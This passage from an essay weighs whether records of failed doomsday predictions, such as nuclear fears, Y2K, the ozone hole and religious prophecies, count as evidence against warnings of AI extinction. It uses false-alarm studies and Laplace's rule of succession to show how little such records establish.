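Landau-Taylor thinks that popular fears of this kind go through the same stages. Intellectuals begin with something that would destroy civilisation if taken far enough, such as covering the entire planet in radioactive cobalt. Their reasoning is usually sound, and few people notice it. Some then try to reach the public with a vivid story of disaster within a decade or two, and their arguments become looser. The careful ones still call the story a model or a possibility, so later events can't prove them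 wrong.

Activists, journalists and novelists retell a prediction of catastrophe without its caveats, and many people believe it. Most believers lose interest after twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. Sometimes a new mechanism replaces the old one, as when fear of nuclear weapons shifted from the blast to fallout and then to nuclear winter.

This account fits the history of nuclear fears well, and it explains how a popular story can fail while the technical question behind it remains unresolved. It also means that the fading of a fear is poor evidence that the danger was unreal. By Landau-Taylor's own account, people forgot nuclear winter mainly because the Cold War ended and campaigners stopped talking about it, neither of which affects what soot does in the stratosphere.

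He sets aside fears that never caught on with the public, such as engineered pandemics and self-replicating nanomachines. He does not claim that the pattern refutes the warning about AI. He wants readers to judge each warning on its technical merits, and to reject any argument that something will happen soon just because it is possible in principle.

### Extinction and lesser harm

Sceptics often list predictions of human extinction alongside predictions of much smaller harms. The table separates the two kinds and shows which predictions have been tested by events.

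| Warning | Predicted harm | Tested by events? |
|---|---|---|
| Dated religious prophecies | End of the present world | Yes, the dates passed |
| Interwar fear of bombing | End of European civilisation | Yes, in 1939–45 |
| *The Population Bomb* | Hundreds of millions of deaths from famine | Yes, in the 1970s |
| *The Limits to Growth* | Fall in population and industry | Not until 2072 |
| Cobalt bombs | Death of everyone on earth | No, nobody built one |
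| Nuclear winter | Worldwide famine, perhaps extinction | Only parts of the mechanism |
| Large Hadron Collider | Destruction of the earth | Yes, since 2008 |

Of the warnings in the table that events have tested, only the religious prophecies and the fear of the collider were about the end of humanity or of its world. H. G. Wells's 1945 announcement that the end of life was close at hand is a third case. All three were wrong, so sceptics are right that no prediction of extinction has come true. But far fewer such predictions have been tested than the sceptics' lists suggest, and experts of the time supported hardly any of them.

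There seems to be no record of any serious writer predicting that trains or electricity would exterminate humanity, so neither adds to the number of failed extinction predictions. The fear of railway madness led to by-laws that sent "insane persons" to a separate carriage. In 1889, after a lineman died among New York's overhead wires in full view of the street, New Yorkers wanted companies to bury the wires. Thomas Edison had animals electrocuted in public as part of his campaign against alternating current, which his competitors sold. Civilian nuclear power, another favourite example, aroused fears of accidents and cancer, not of extinction.

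### Warnings that came true

A list that includes lesser harms should also include the correct warnings about them. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using it before the government noticed the harm. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. By 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. Cigarette companies disputed the link for decades, and tobacco killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century.

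Both cases appear in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two large reports on dangers that governments recognised too late. The first, from 2001, included asbestos and the collapse of overfished fish stocks. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts the deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, in the hundreds of thousands.

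The blogger algon33 claims that the sceptics' own examples support the other side. He writes that television did make people worse at reading complex books, that machines did put textile workers out of work, and that writing did weaken the memory of people who had once recited epics. He admits that the doomsayers got many details wrong and that most of these changes were worth having. He adds that people in the past might disagree that the changes were worth having, since they valued some of what later generations lost.

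algon33 chose all of his examples, including the four he gives to an imaginary sceptic, so his list is open to the same objection as the coffee story. He is also generous in judging which predictions came true. Critics of Dungeons & Dragons said that it would draw children into devil worship. He counts them as right because hardly anyone now minds a devil or an orc as the hero of a story, but satanism is still a tiny religion. All of his cases concern social change, so they don't show that anyone can foresee an extinction.

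### How a list of failures misleads

Readers can't tell from lists such as these whether most warnings are wrong. Suppose people have issued 200 warnings about new products and 60 were correct. Someone who collects only the mistaken ones has 140 to choose from, enough to fill a website. If 140 had been correct instead, the collector would still have 60 mistakes, and the website would look much the same.

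Memory has a similar effect even when nobody is trying to make a point. People soon come to see a correct warning as ordinary knowledge, so those who avoid cigarettes do not think of themselves as following a prediction. They remember failed predictions as predictions, and may still find them funny a century later. People who compile lists of failed predictions also tend to count unresolved ones as failures, as many do with nuclear winter, and to count the same prophet several times.

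### The European study of false alarms

A fairer test would check each of a set of alleged false alarms against the evidence. Hansen and Tickner did this for health and environmental scares in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 European report. They wanted to know whether the precautionary principle, the rule that authorities should act against a serious danger before it is proven, leads to much needless regulation. The editors of the 2001 report had invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable.

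Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of works, several of them by critics of regulation. For each case they looked for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews, and then articles in scientific journals.

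They counted a case as a "false positive" only if a regulator had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the danger was not real. The 88 cases in their list divide as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
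| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were American regulators' reluctance to approve irradiated food, a decision to plant extra maize against a blight that did little damage the following year, and, most seriously, the American swine flu campaign of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme because of reports of a rare nerve disease, with 107 cases and six deaths by mid-December. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner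 still think the decision to vaccinate was defensible on the evidence available at the time.

Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms out of 88 cases include only those that led to government regulation. Most people would call the scare over the MMR vaccine a false alarm, since large studies found no link with autism. Hansen and Tickner agree about the science but left the scare out because no government restricted the vaccine. They left out the scare about coffee and pancreatic cancer for the same reason. If all 11 of the unregulated alarms were baseless, which is doubtful, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 15, still well short of the 28 real risks.

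The study's count of real risks is also open to challenge. The study was first published as a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the idea but objected that the study classed many uncertain risks as real. He said, for instance, that it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. By those standards, a danger that does not exist could be counted as real. His objection has some merit, since the "real" risks include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which American regulators regard as safe.

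In a hostile review published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance complained that the level of confidence was the authors' own judgement and that the whole European report was political. It also wrongly claimed that the report left the MMR question open.

Hansen and Tickner also overstate their case when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored. The report's editors chose those dangers because they had been ignored, while the 88 alleged false alarms came from other people's lists, so the two groups can't be compared. The study also doesn't show what share of all warnings are correct, because it included only warnings that someone had called false alarms.

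The study's result weakens lists of failed predictions more than it weakens scepticism in general. People who set out to list needless scares included at least some real dangers, and many more that remained in doubt. One of the real dangers they listed was the thinning of the ozone layer, which governments limited by phasing out the chemicals responsible. None of the 88 cases was a prediction of human extinction, so the study doesn't change the sceptics' record on that subject.

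## Predictions that failed because people acted or were lucky

A predicted disaster can fail to happen because the danger was never real, because people averted it, or because it was real but happened not to strike. Suppose a smoke alarm wakes a family at night. The cause might be burnt toast, a pan of burning oil that someone smothers with a lid, or a cigarette that smoulders in the sofa and goes out by itself. The house survives in each case, but only the toast was a false alarm, and a family that counts all three as false alarms may take the battery out.

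The prediction version of the track-record argument counts all three as failures. That is reasonable as a record of whether the disasters came, but it doesn't show whether the warnings deserved belief. A long list of averted dangers would justify some optimism, because it would suggest that people usually respond in time. But they responded because they believed the warnings, so the list can't be a reason to stop believing them.

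### The ozone layer

The thinning of the ozone layer is the best-documented danger that people averted, although it has appeared on lists of needless scares. Ozone in the stratosphere, high above the ground, absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 scientists reported a surprisingly large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers then worked out that chlorine does far more damage where it is cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting the production of CFCs and similar chemicals. Chlorine levels in the air near the ground peaked in 1993 and have fallen since.

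*What would have happened to the ozone layer...* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3 percent a year without limit. That world lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. The polar losses lasted all year instead of one season. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing within five years. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

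These projections assume that nobody would have acted for almost 80 years. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) thought this unlikely, because the evidence of harm would have kept growing. To estimate what the treaty had achieved by 2013, they ran a model twice with the actual weather of the period, once with the measured amounts of the chemicals and once with production growing by 3 percent a year from 1987.

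The run with the measured amounts closely matched satellite observations, which is a reason to trust the run without the treaty. Without the treaty, the Antarctic hole of 2013 would have been about 40 percent larger. A hole would also have opened over the Arctic in the spring of 2011, after an unusually cold winter. Ultraviolet radiation would have been 8 to 12 percent stronger in the populated parts of Australia and New Zealand, where death rates from skin cancer are already the highest in the world.

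Nobody can observe the world without the treaty, but scientists can check whether the real world behaves as the theory predicts. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* (McKenzie et al., 2019) did this for UV radiation at the ground. According to the review *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, the study used instruments at 17 sites, most with clean air, and found little or no change in UV between 1996 and 2018. That agrees with the model that includes the treaty. Without the treaty, UV in the mid-latitudes should have risen by about 20 percent since the early 1990s. Good measurements began only then, so they can't confirm the increase that probably took place in the 1980s.

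Wang, Solomon and colleagues found in *Fingerprinting the Recovery of Antarctic Ozone* that natural variation alone is unlikely to explain the ozone's recovery. A fall in ozone-destroying chemicals should raise ozone at particular heights and in particular months, while greenhouse gases should raise it in a different pattern. Satellite data for 2005 to 2018 closely matched the expected pattern, and the falling chemicals accounted for more of the match than greenhouse gases did. However, Wang and colleagues examined only one model in detail, and no clear recovery has yet emerged in October and November, probably because of recent wildfires and a volcanic eruption.

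The size of the ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence about the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization's ozone bulletin (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, because an unusually strong ring of wind around Antarctica kept the air cold over a wide area. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, quotes a scientist's estimate that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, WMO expects ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066 if current policies continue.

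The warning about ozone was therefore correct, and governments prevented the worst of the harm by acting on it. However, the harm that Newman and colleagues projected, much more dangerous sunlight, fell far short of human extinction.

### Y2K

The Y2K bug, which Pinker uses as an example of a delusion, is a harder case. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in January 2000 they might take "00" for 1900 and get interest payments or delivery dates wrong. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the country had spent about $100 billion on the bug. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* puts British spending at £20 billion, and Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* gives worldwide estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion.

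Hundreds of faults appeared after the date change, but none caused serious disruption. Some American Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. Computer Weekly said such failures would have been big news in any other week and seemed trivial only because people had expected an apocalypse.

The people who had organised the repairs concluded that their work had succeeded, but they were not neutral judges. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), created under United Nations auspices, said that millions of officials, managers and technicians had averted a crisis. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary, in a report with a chapter on the committee's own contributions. Slate complains that the committee avoided inquiring deeply into whether the money was well spent, and that no other official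 or academic body took up the question afterwards.

Sceptics pointed to Italy, Spain and Russia, which spent less per head than the United States and had few failures. They argued that if the repairs had prevented a catastrophe, countries that did less should have suffered more. The committee admitted that the low number of failures abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Countries that started late could use tools and lessons from those that started early, so they got more repairs for their money. Many countries did a lot of work in the last two months of 1999, and some set their computers' clocks back. Multinational companies fixed their foreign branches and influenced the countries around them. Where repairs were unfinished, extra staff stood by or switched to manual operation. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that poorer countries depended less on computers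 and were more used to coping when things went wrong.

These explanations are plausible, but people thought of most of them after the surprise. They would be more convincing if someone had used them in 1999 to predict that Italy would be fine. The committee's ignorance is easier to document. It had already complained in its February 1999 report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, that acceptable assessments of foreign countries were very difficult to get.

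The comparison shows that a country could spend much less than the United States and still avoid a breakdown, so the more extreme forecasts, which predicted chaos wherever preparation lagged, were wrong. It also suggests that some American spending was unnecessary, although it can't show how much, because American systems were more numerous and more closely connected.

Comparing how countries fared with Y2K can't show that the United States would have been safe if it had done nothing. By June 1999 nearly all of the more than 170 countries that sent delegates to a United Nations meeting had started a serious national effort, so there was no large group of countries without one to compare with the rest. The reports of failures are unreliable too. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, officially reported no incidents, though reliable news services had reported many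 there.

A better test of the bug itself was to set the clock on a copy of a computer system to 1 January 2000. Programs that failed had a real fault, regardless of what happened in Italy. But tests also showed that part of the alarm was false. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and medical devices, to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing pointed to a rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs can't explain the difference, because the tests measured how often chips were faulty before any repairs.

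Y2K was therefore partly an averted danger and partly a false alarm. The faults in business software were real and would have caused a lot of trouble if left unfixed, but the fear that chips would fail everywhere and bring down power stations was mostly wrong. Pinker's example is evidence against the fear about chips, but not against the concern about business software.

The CFO's headline offered a third explanation, that companies which had done no work were "plain lucky". Luck can explain one careless company's escape, but it can't easily explain thousands, because many would have failed if each had been in serious danger.

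### Nuclear near misses

Luck is much harder to rule out with nuclear war, because there is only one world to observe. *Memetic Judo #1* counts nuclear war as a real danger that global cooperation averted, "with several terrifying near-misses". Historians have documented several such incidents but disagree about how close each came to war.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on the submarine, is widely credited with stopping him. But accounts differ on whether Arkhipov changed the captain's mind or the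 captain calmed down by himself, and preparing the torpedo was still some way short of firing it.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Popular accounts credit Petrov with saving the world, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, is more cautious, because Soviet leaders would probably have wanted other evidence of an attack before launching their own missiles.

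Six weeks later, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet forces put some of their aircraft on alert. A 1990 American intelligence review concluded that Soviet leaders may really have feared an attack. Drawing on archives from the former Soviet bloc, the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that they had not feared one and that the war scare was largely a myth.

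People worried about nuclear war can point to the dangerous errors that machines and people made in each incident, while those less worried can point out that other people or machines caught the errors, as the system's designers intended. Deciding between these views would require knowing how often such an incident would end in war if it happened a hundred times, which can't be observed because nobody can rerun 27 October 1962 with a different officer aboard.

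The years of peace don't settle it either. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, which makes 77 years in which at least two rival powers have had nuclear weapons without a nuclear war. The probability of that is

0.999⁷⁷ ≈ 0.93 if the risk is 0.1 percent a year, and

0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.46 if it is 1 percent a year.

The two risks differ by a factor of ten, but 77 years without a nuclear war is only about twice as probable under the lower one. Someone who thought them equally likely in 1949 should now favour the lower one by two to one. The record is much stronger evidence against a very high risk. At 10 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been about one in 3,300. The record therefore discredits forecasters such as Morgenthau, but it can't show that the danger was negligible. Drawing either conclusion from it also assumes that a nuclear war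 would have left survivors to observe that it had happened.

A person who has driven home drunk twenty times without an accident has learned little about the danger, but an insurer with records of thousands of drunk drivers can measure it. Someone who doubts the risk of nuclear war has only one world's history to go on, which, like the single driver's record, shows little about how likely such a war is.

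### Telling an averted disaster from an excuse

People whose predictions fail can always reply that someone averted the disaster. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, told her followers that a great flood would come on 21 December and that visitors from space would rescue them. When no flood came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. Her explanation has the same form as the Senate committee's explanation of Y2K, that disaster was coming and people's hard work averted it.

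The cases differ in the other evidence for them. People could test whether old software would misread the date before the year 2000 arrived, and laboratory work showed that chlorine destroys ozone. Only Martin's own messages suggested that a flood was coming or that light could stop it. A claim that people averted a disaster is therefore much more credible if researchers have confirmed what caused the danger and how the remedy works without relying on the disaster's absence as evidence.

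It also helps to compare places that used a remedy with places that didn't. If the remedy made the difference, the places without it should have done worse, unless there is a good reason they didn't. For Y2K, this evidence is weak, and some of it counts against the claim that the remedy made the difference. For the ozone layer, no such comparison is possible because the whole planet shares it, so researchers have to use models instead.

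A prediction that something will happen unless people act isn't wrong if they act and it doesn't happen. Ehrlich can't defend his famine predictions this way, because he said that hundreds of millions would starve whatever anyone did. A conditional prediction can still be wrong if people don't act. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow warned that unless the powers restricted nuclear weapons, some would certainly go off within ten years. They banned most kinds of nuclear test in 1963, but the world's stockpile nearly doubled during the decade, and nobody used a nuclear weapon in war.

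Snow can't appeal to luck either, because he had called the outcome certain. Someone who gives a disaster a 10 percent chance can reasonably say that the risk was real even though the disaster didn't happen, but can't keep saying so forever. If a forecaster gave a 10 percent chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters and those estimates were right, the chance that none would happen would be about 1 in 200.

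The table applies these tests to the claims of aversion.

| Predicted disaster | Cause confirmed separately? | Comparison group? | Forecast conditional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Yes, by experiment and observation | No, only models | Yes |
| Y2K faults in business software | Yes, by setting clocks forward | Weak, partly unfavourable | Yes |
| Y2K faults in embedded chips | No, tests found very few | Weak, partly unfavourable | Yes |
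| Nuclear war | Partly, from recorded errors | No | Sometimes |
| Martin's flood | No | No | No |

Sceptics should accept the same standard. When a predicted disaster does not happen, it is easy to say either that the warning was a false alarm or that the disaster was averted, but neither claim is worth much without evidence about the danger itself.

Will Petillo, who contributed the list of averted dangers in *Memetic Judo #1*, draws a stronger conclusion than his cases support. Counting only warnings with wide support among experts, he lists overpopulation, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war. He judges the overpopulation warning false and the others real or probably real dangers that people have averted so far, at least in part. He concludes that people should assume by default that the danger from AI is real, though he admits that he compiled the list from memory and that his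 verdicts are subjective. Of the four, only the ozone hole clearly passes the tests above, and it did not threaten human extinction. Nuclear war comes closer to an existential danger, but nobody can say how much of the peace was due to cooperation and how much to luck.

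## How much probability a record of failures supports

After setting aside the disasters that people averted or escaped by luck, a sceptic still has a long list of predictions that were wrong. The sceptic then needs a formula to convert the number of past failures into a probability that the next warning is right. The best-known one is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in 1774.

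### Laplace's rule

If an experiment has succeeded s times in n trials, the rule gives the probability that it will succeed next time as

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that the trials are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the others. He also assumed a uniform prior, which means that before seeing any evidence, he treated every possible chance of success from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely.

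The formula can be derived with darts. A blindfolded player throws a dart at a line and is equally likely to hit any point on it. The dart's position represents the unknown chance of success, so a dart 30 percent of the way along means a chance of 30 percent. Each trial is another dart thrown the same way, and it counts as a success if it lands to the left of the first dart. After n trials, the n + 1 darts divide the line into n + 2 gaps. An observer who knows the order of the darts, but not the distances between them, should think the next dart equally likely to land in any gap. If s trials have succeeded, s + 1 of the gaps are to the left of the first dart, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

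In the prediction version of the track-record argument, a trial is a prediction of catastrophe and a success is a prediction that comes true. Long lists of dates for the end of the world run to about 180 entries, so 200 failures is a realistic round number. With no successes, the chance that the next prediction is right is

(0 + 1)/(200 + 2) = 1/202, or about 0.5 percent.

After 20 failures the rule gives 1/22, or 4.5 percent. That is about twice the 2.2 percent that the same failures supported for someone who considered only two possible rates, one in ten and one in a hundred. The uniform prior also allows much higher rates, and it takes a longer record to make them negligible.

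People who worry about extinction also use the rule. The philosopher Toby Ord described it at a seminar of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which recommended it as a simple way to get a prior for events that have never happened.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days in 5,000 years of history and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds would be incomparably greater for someone who understood what regulates the days and seasons, a qualification quoted in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026). The rule is meant for someone who knows only the record.

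### Other priors

On the uniform prior, someone who has not yet looked at any predictions of doom expects half of them to come true. Few people are so credulous, and a different prior gives a different answer. Many of the alternatives fit the general formula

(s + a)/(n + a + b),

where a and b act like imaginary successes and failures added to the real ones. Laplace's rule sets both to 1. The British scientist Harold Jeffreys recommended setting both to ½, which puts more weight on rates close to 0 or 100 percent. After 200 failures his prior gives 0.5/201, or about 0.25 percent, half of Laplace's figure.

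Another alternative responds to an odd consequence of Laplace's rule, which is that the rule can never make a general law probable. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote an example from the Victorian mathematician Augustus De Morgan. If somebody has examined 100 things and found them all alike, and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being like the first 100. By the same reasoning, after 200 failed predictions of doom there is an even chance that at least one of the next 200 will come true, and a sceptic who quotes the figure of 0.5 percent must accept this too.

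In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested giving a 50 percent chance to there being no exceptions at all, and dividing the other 50 percent evenly among the possible rates of exceptions, as Laplace did. After 200 failed predictions, the chance that exceptions are possible has fallen to 1/202. If they are possible, the chance that the next prediction is one is also 1/202. The overall chance that the next prediction comes true is the product of the two, about 1 in 41,000.

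The table compares these priors with the prior of someone who thought, before looking at the record, that only about one such prediction in a thousand comes true (a = 1 and b = 999).

| Prior | Chance before seeing the record | Chance after 200 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 0.5% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 0.25% |
| Haldane | 25% | 0.0025% |
| One in a thousand | 0.1% | 0.083% |

The highest answer in the last column is about 200 times the lowest, even though every row uses the same record. The person in the bottom row learned almost nothing from the list, because she already expected nearly every prediction on it to fail.

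Haldane's prior is the most useful to a sceptic, and it suits messianic prophecy. There may be no god who plans to end the world, in which case every such prophecy was bound to fail. The prior is harder to defend for technology, where it means starting with a 50 percent chance that no invention could ever destroy humanity. Someone who believes that needs reasons from physics and biology, which a list of failed prophets doesn't provide.

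Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors are both supposed to express ignorance, but they lead to different answers. Martin and colleagues find this suspicious and propose a method that needs no prior. The "rule of three" is a simpler way to avoid priors. If something has not happened in n independent trials, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about 3/n. For 200 failed predictions, the limit is 1.5 percent. That is strong evidence against the view that a tenth of such predictions are right, but it is consistent with one in a hundred being right.

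### Copied predictions

All of these calculations treat the 200 predictions as separate tests, but many of the predictions depended on the same reasoning. People who believed the world would last 6,000 years expected it to end in 1862, 1975 or 1997, depending on when they thought it had been created. Other prophets predicted the end more than once. Cotton Mather, a Puritan minister in Massachusetts, named three years between 1697 and 1736, and the American evangelist Herbert W. Armstrong named four between 1936 and 1975. As with Harold Camping's dates, if a method is worthless, its later failures add little evidence beyond the first.

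Anthropologists know this as Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented evidence from 350 cultures about how marriage customs develop. Francis Galton objected that cultures borrow customs from their neighbours or inherit them from common ancestors, so Tylor had fewer than 350 independent pieces of evidence.

Suppose that the 200 predictions came from 10 original calculations, each of which 20 people used, and that predictions from the same calculation always failed together. The record would then contain only 10 independent trials, and Laplace's rule would give 1/12, or about 8 percent, instead of 0.5 percent. If the predictions in each group were only partly alike, the answer would be somewhere in between. Survey statisticians have a formula for this situation, which they use when they interview several people in the same household. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group of 20,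 it reduces the 200 cases to

200/(1 + 0.5 × 19) ≈ 19.

Laplace's rule then gives about 5 percent. This estimate is rough because the formula was designed for a different purpose, but it shows how much weaker a record of failures is as evidence when some of the predictions were copied from others.

Predictions can also fail together because a single fact decides them all. Mueller quotes several people who expected a nuclear war, and the same decades of peace proved them all wrong. Another dozen quotations from the 1950s would lengthen his list without adding another period in which a war might have broken out.

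An extreme case shows why counting failures is unreliable. If a crank announced a new date for the end of the world every day for ten years, he would add about 3,650 failures to the record. Under the rule, the next warning's chance of being right would fall from 1 in 202 to about 1 in 3,850, even though his announcements would give nobody a good reason to worry less about AI or anything else.

Predictions based on the 6,000-year calculation have failed so often that a new date derived from it deserves hardly any belief. These failures count against a warning about AI only to the extent that the warning is comparable with them. If a sceptic excludes the religious prophecies as too different, the only clear predictions of extinction on the usual lists that events have tested are Wells's announcement and the fear of the Large Hadron Collider. With two failures in two trials, Laplace's rule gives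 the next such prediction a 1/4 probability of being right, but that figure depends far more on the rule's uniform prior than on the two cases.

### Counting safe years

The event version uses years instead of predictions. Each year is a trial, and the outcome in question is the destruction of humanity. After n safe years, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next year will be safe, then (n + 2)/(n + 3) for the year after that, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels, and the probability of m more safe years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of disaster within m years is therefore

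m/(n + m + 1).

Human beings have existed for roughly 300,000 years. On that record, the risk for the next century is

100/300,101 ≈ 0.03 percent.

If the count starts in 1945, when people first used nuclear weapons, there have been 81 safe years, and the risk for the next century is

100/182 ≈ 55 percent.

Neither figure is a serious estimate. The lower one treats a year in the Stone Age as a test of whether humanity can live with nuclear weapons. The higher one comes mostly from the uniform prior, which gives a new danger a 50 percent chance of striking in its first year. Somebody who applied the rule in 1945 would have put the chance of extinction within a century at 99 percent. Both figures come from applying the same formula to humanity's survival so far, and they differ by a factor of more than 1,600 only because they count different years as trials.

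A long record of survival is particularly misleading when the danger changes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats an old example in which the rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance. The rule favors the man because he has already lived more years, but the child is more likely to survive the next one because the risk of death is much higher at 80 than at ten.

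The unit of time can also affect the answer. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes for ten years. One counts the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet as well. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52 percent. Sevilla and Erdil replace both calculations with a formula that gives the same answer in any unit. After T years without an event, the chance of another t years without one is

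1/(1 + t/T).

For the 81 years since 1945, this still gives a 55 percent chance of disaster in the next century, so the result here depends almost entirely on the starting date and very little on the choice of unit. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula performs badly when the event probably takes a long time to occur and the observation period is short. Both conditions may well apply to the nuclear age.

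A sceptic could count inventions instead of years. *A toy model for technological existential risk* does this using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are fairly harmless technologies, and a black ball is one that causes human extinction. Humanity has drawn only white balls so far. By Laplace's rule, the risk over the next century depends on how many more balls humanity draws. If it draws a tenth as many as it has so far, the risk is about 9 percent, and if it draws as many again, the risk is about 50 percent. These figures are no more reliable than the others, but they show that a sceptic can't assume that counting trials will give a low probability.

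*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* proposes replacing the 50 percent chance in the first year with a more reasonable figure, based on similar cases where there are any. For nuclear war, that could be the historical frequency of all-out wars between the two most powerful countries. Suppose someone in 1945 had put the chance of human extinction at 1 in 1,000 for the first year. With that prior (again with a = 1 and b = 999), the risk over the following century would have been 9.1 percent. After 81 safe years, the risk for the next century is 8.5 percent. This calculation is more sensible than the one that gave 55 percent, but its answer comes almost entirely from the initial 1 in 1,000, and the years of survival have barely changed it.

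### How little 81 years can distinguish

Even without a prior, the record since 1945 is too short to be strong evidence for a low annual risk over one ten times higher. The 77 years without a nuclear war since the Soviet Union got the bomb are only about twice as likely if the risk is 0.1 percent a year as if it is 1 percent. The ratio is about the same for the 81 years without extinction (the chances of surviving them are 0.92 and 0.44), even before any allowance for the bias that survival may introduce. Over the next hundred years, however, an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent, and one of 1 percent a year adds up to 63 percent. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower risk by twenty to one. The record since 1945 hardly distinguishes at all between risks of 0.01 and 0.1 percent a year.

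Research on ordinary wars has the same difficulty, even though wars are common enough to count. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about long peace WWII* (2018) describes a study by Aaron Clauset, who examined whether the decades after the Second World War were unusually peaceful. There were only five large wars between 1940 and 2003, about one every 12.8 years. Clauset compared the lull to getting few heads in a run of fair coin flips, which can happen by chance. Using his models, he estimated that the pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. He still thought the peace was important, and did not rule out that democracy and diplomacy had caused it. Eight decades without an extinction is likewise too short a record to establish that the risk of one is tiny.

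### The bound on natural extinction

For natural dangers the record is thousands of times longer, and the event version is much stronger. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to put an upper bound on the combined risk from asteroids, volcanic eruptions and every other natural cause, including unknown ones. They asked how high the risk could be before humanity's survival became too improbable to believe, and did not try to estimate the risk itself.

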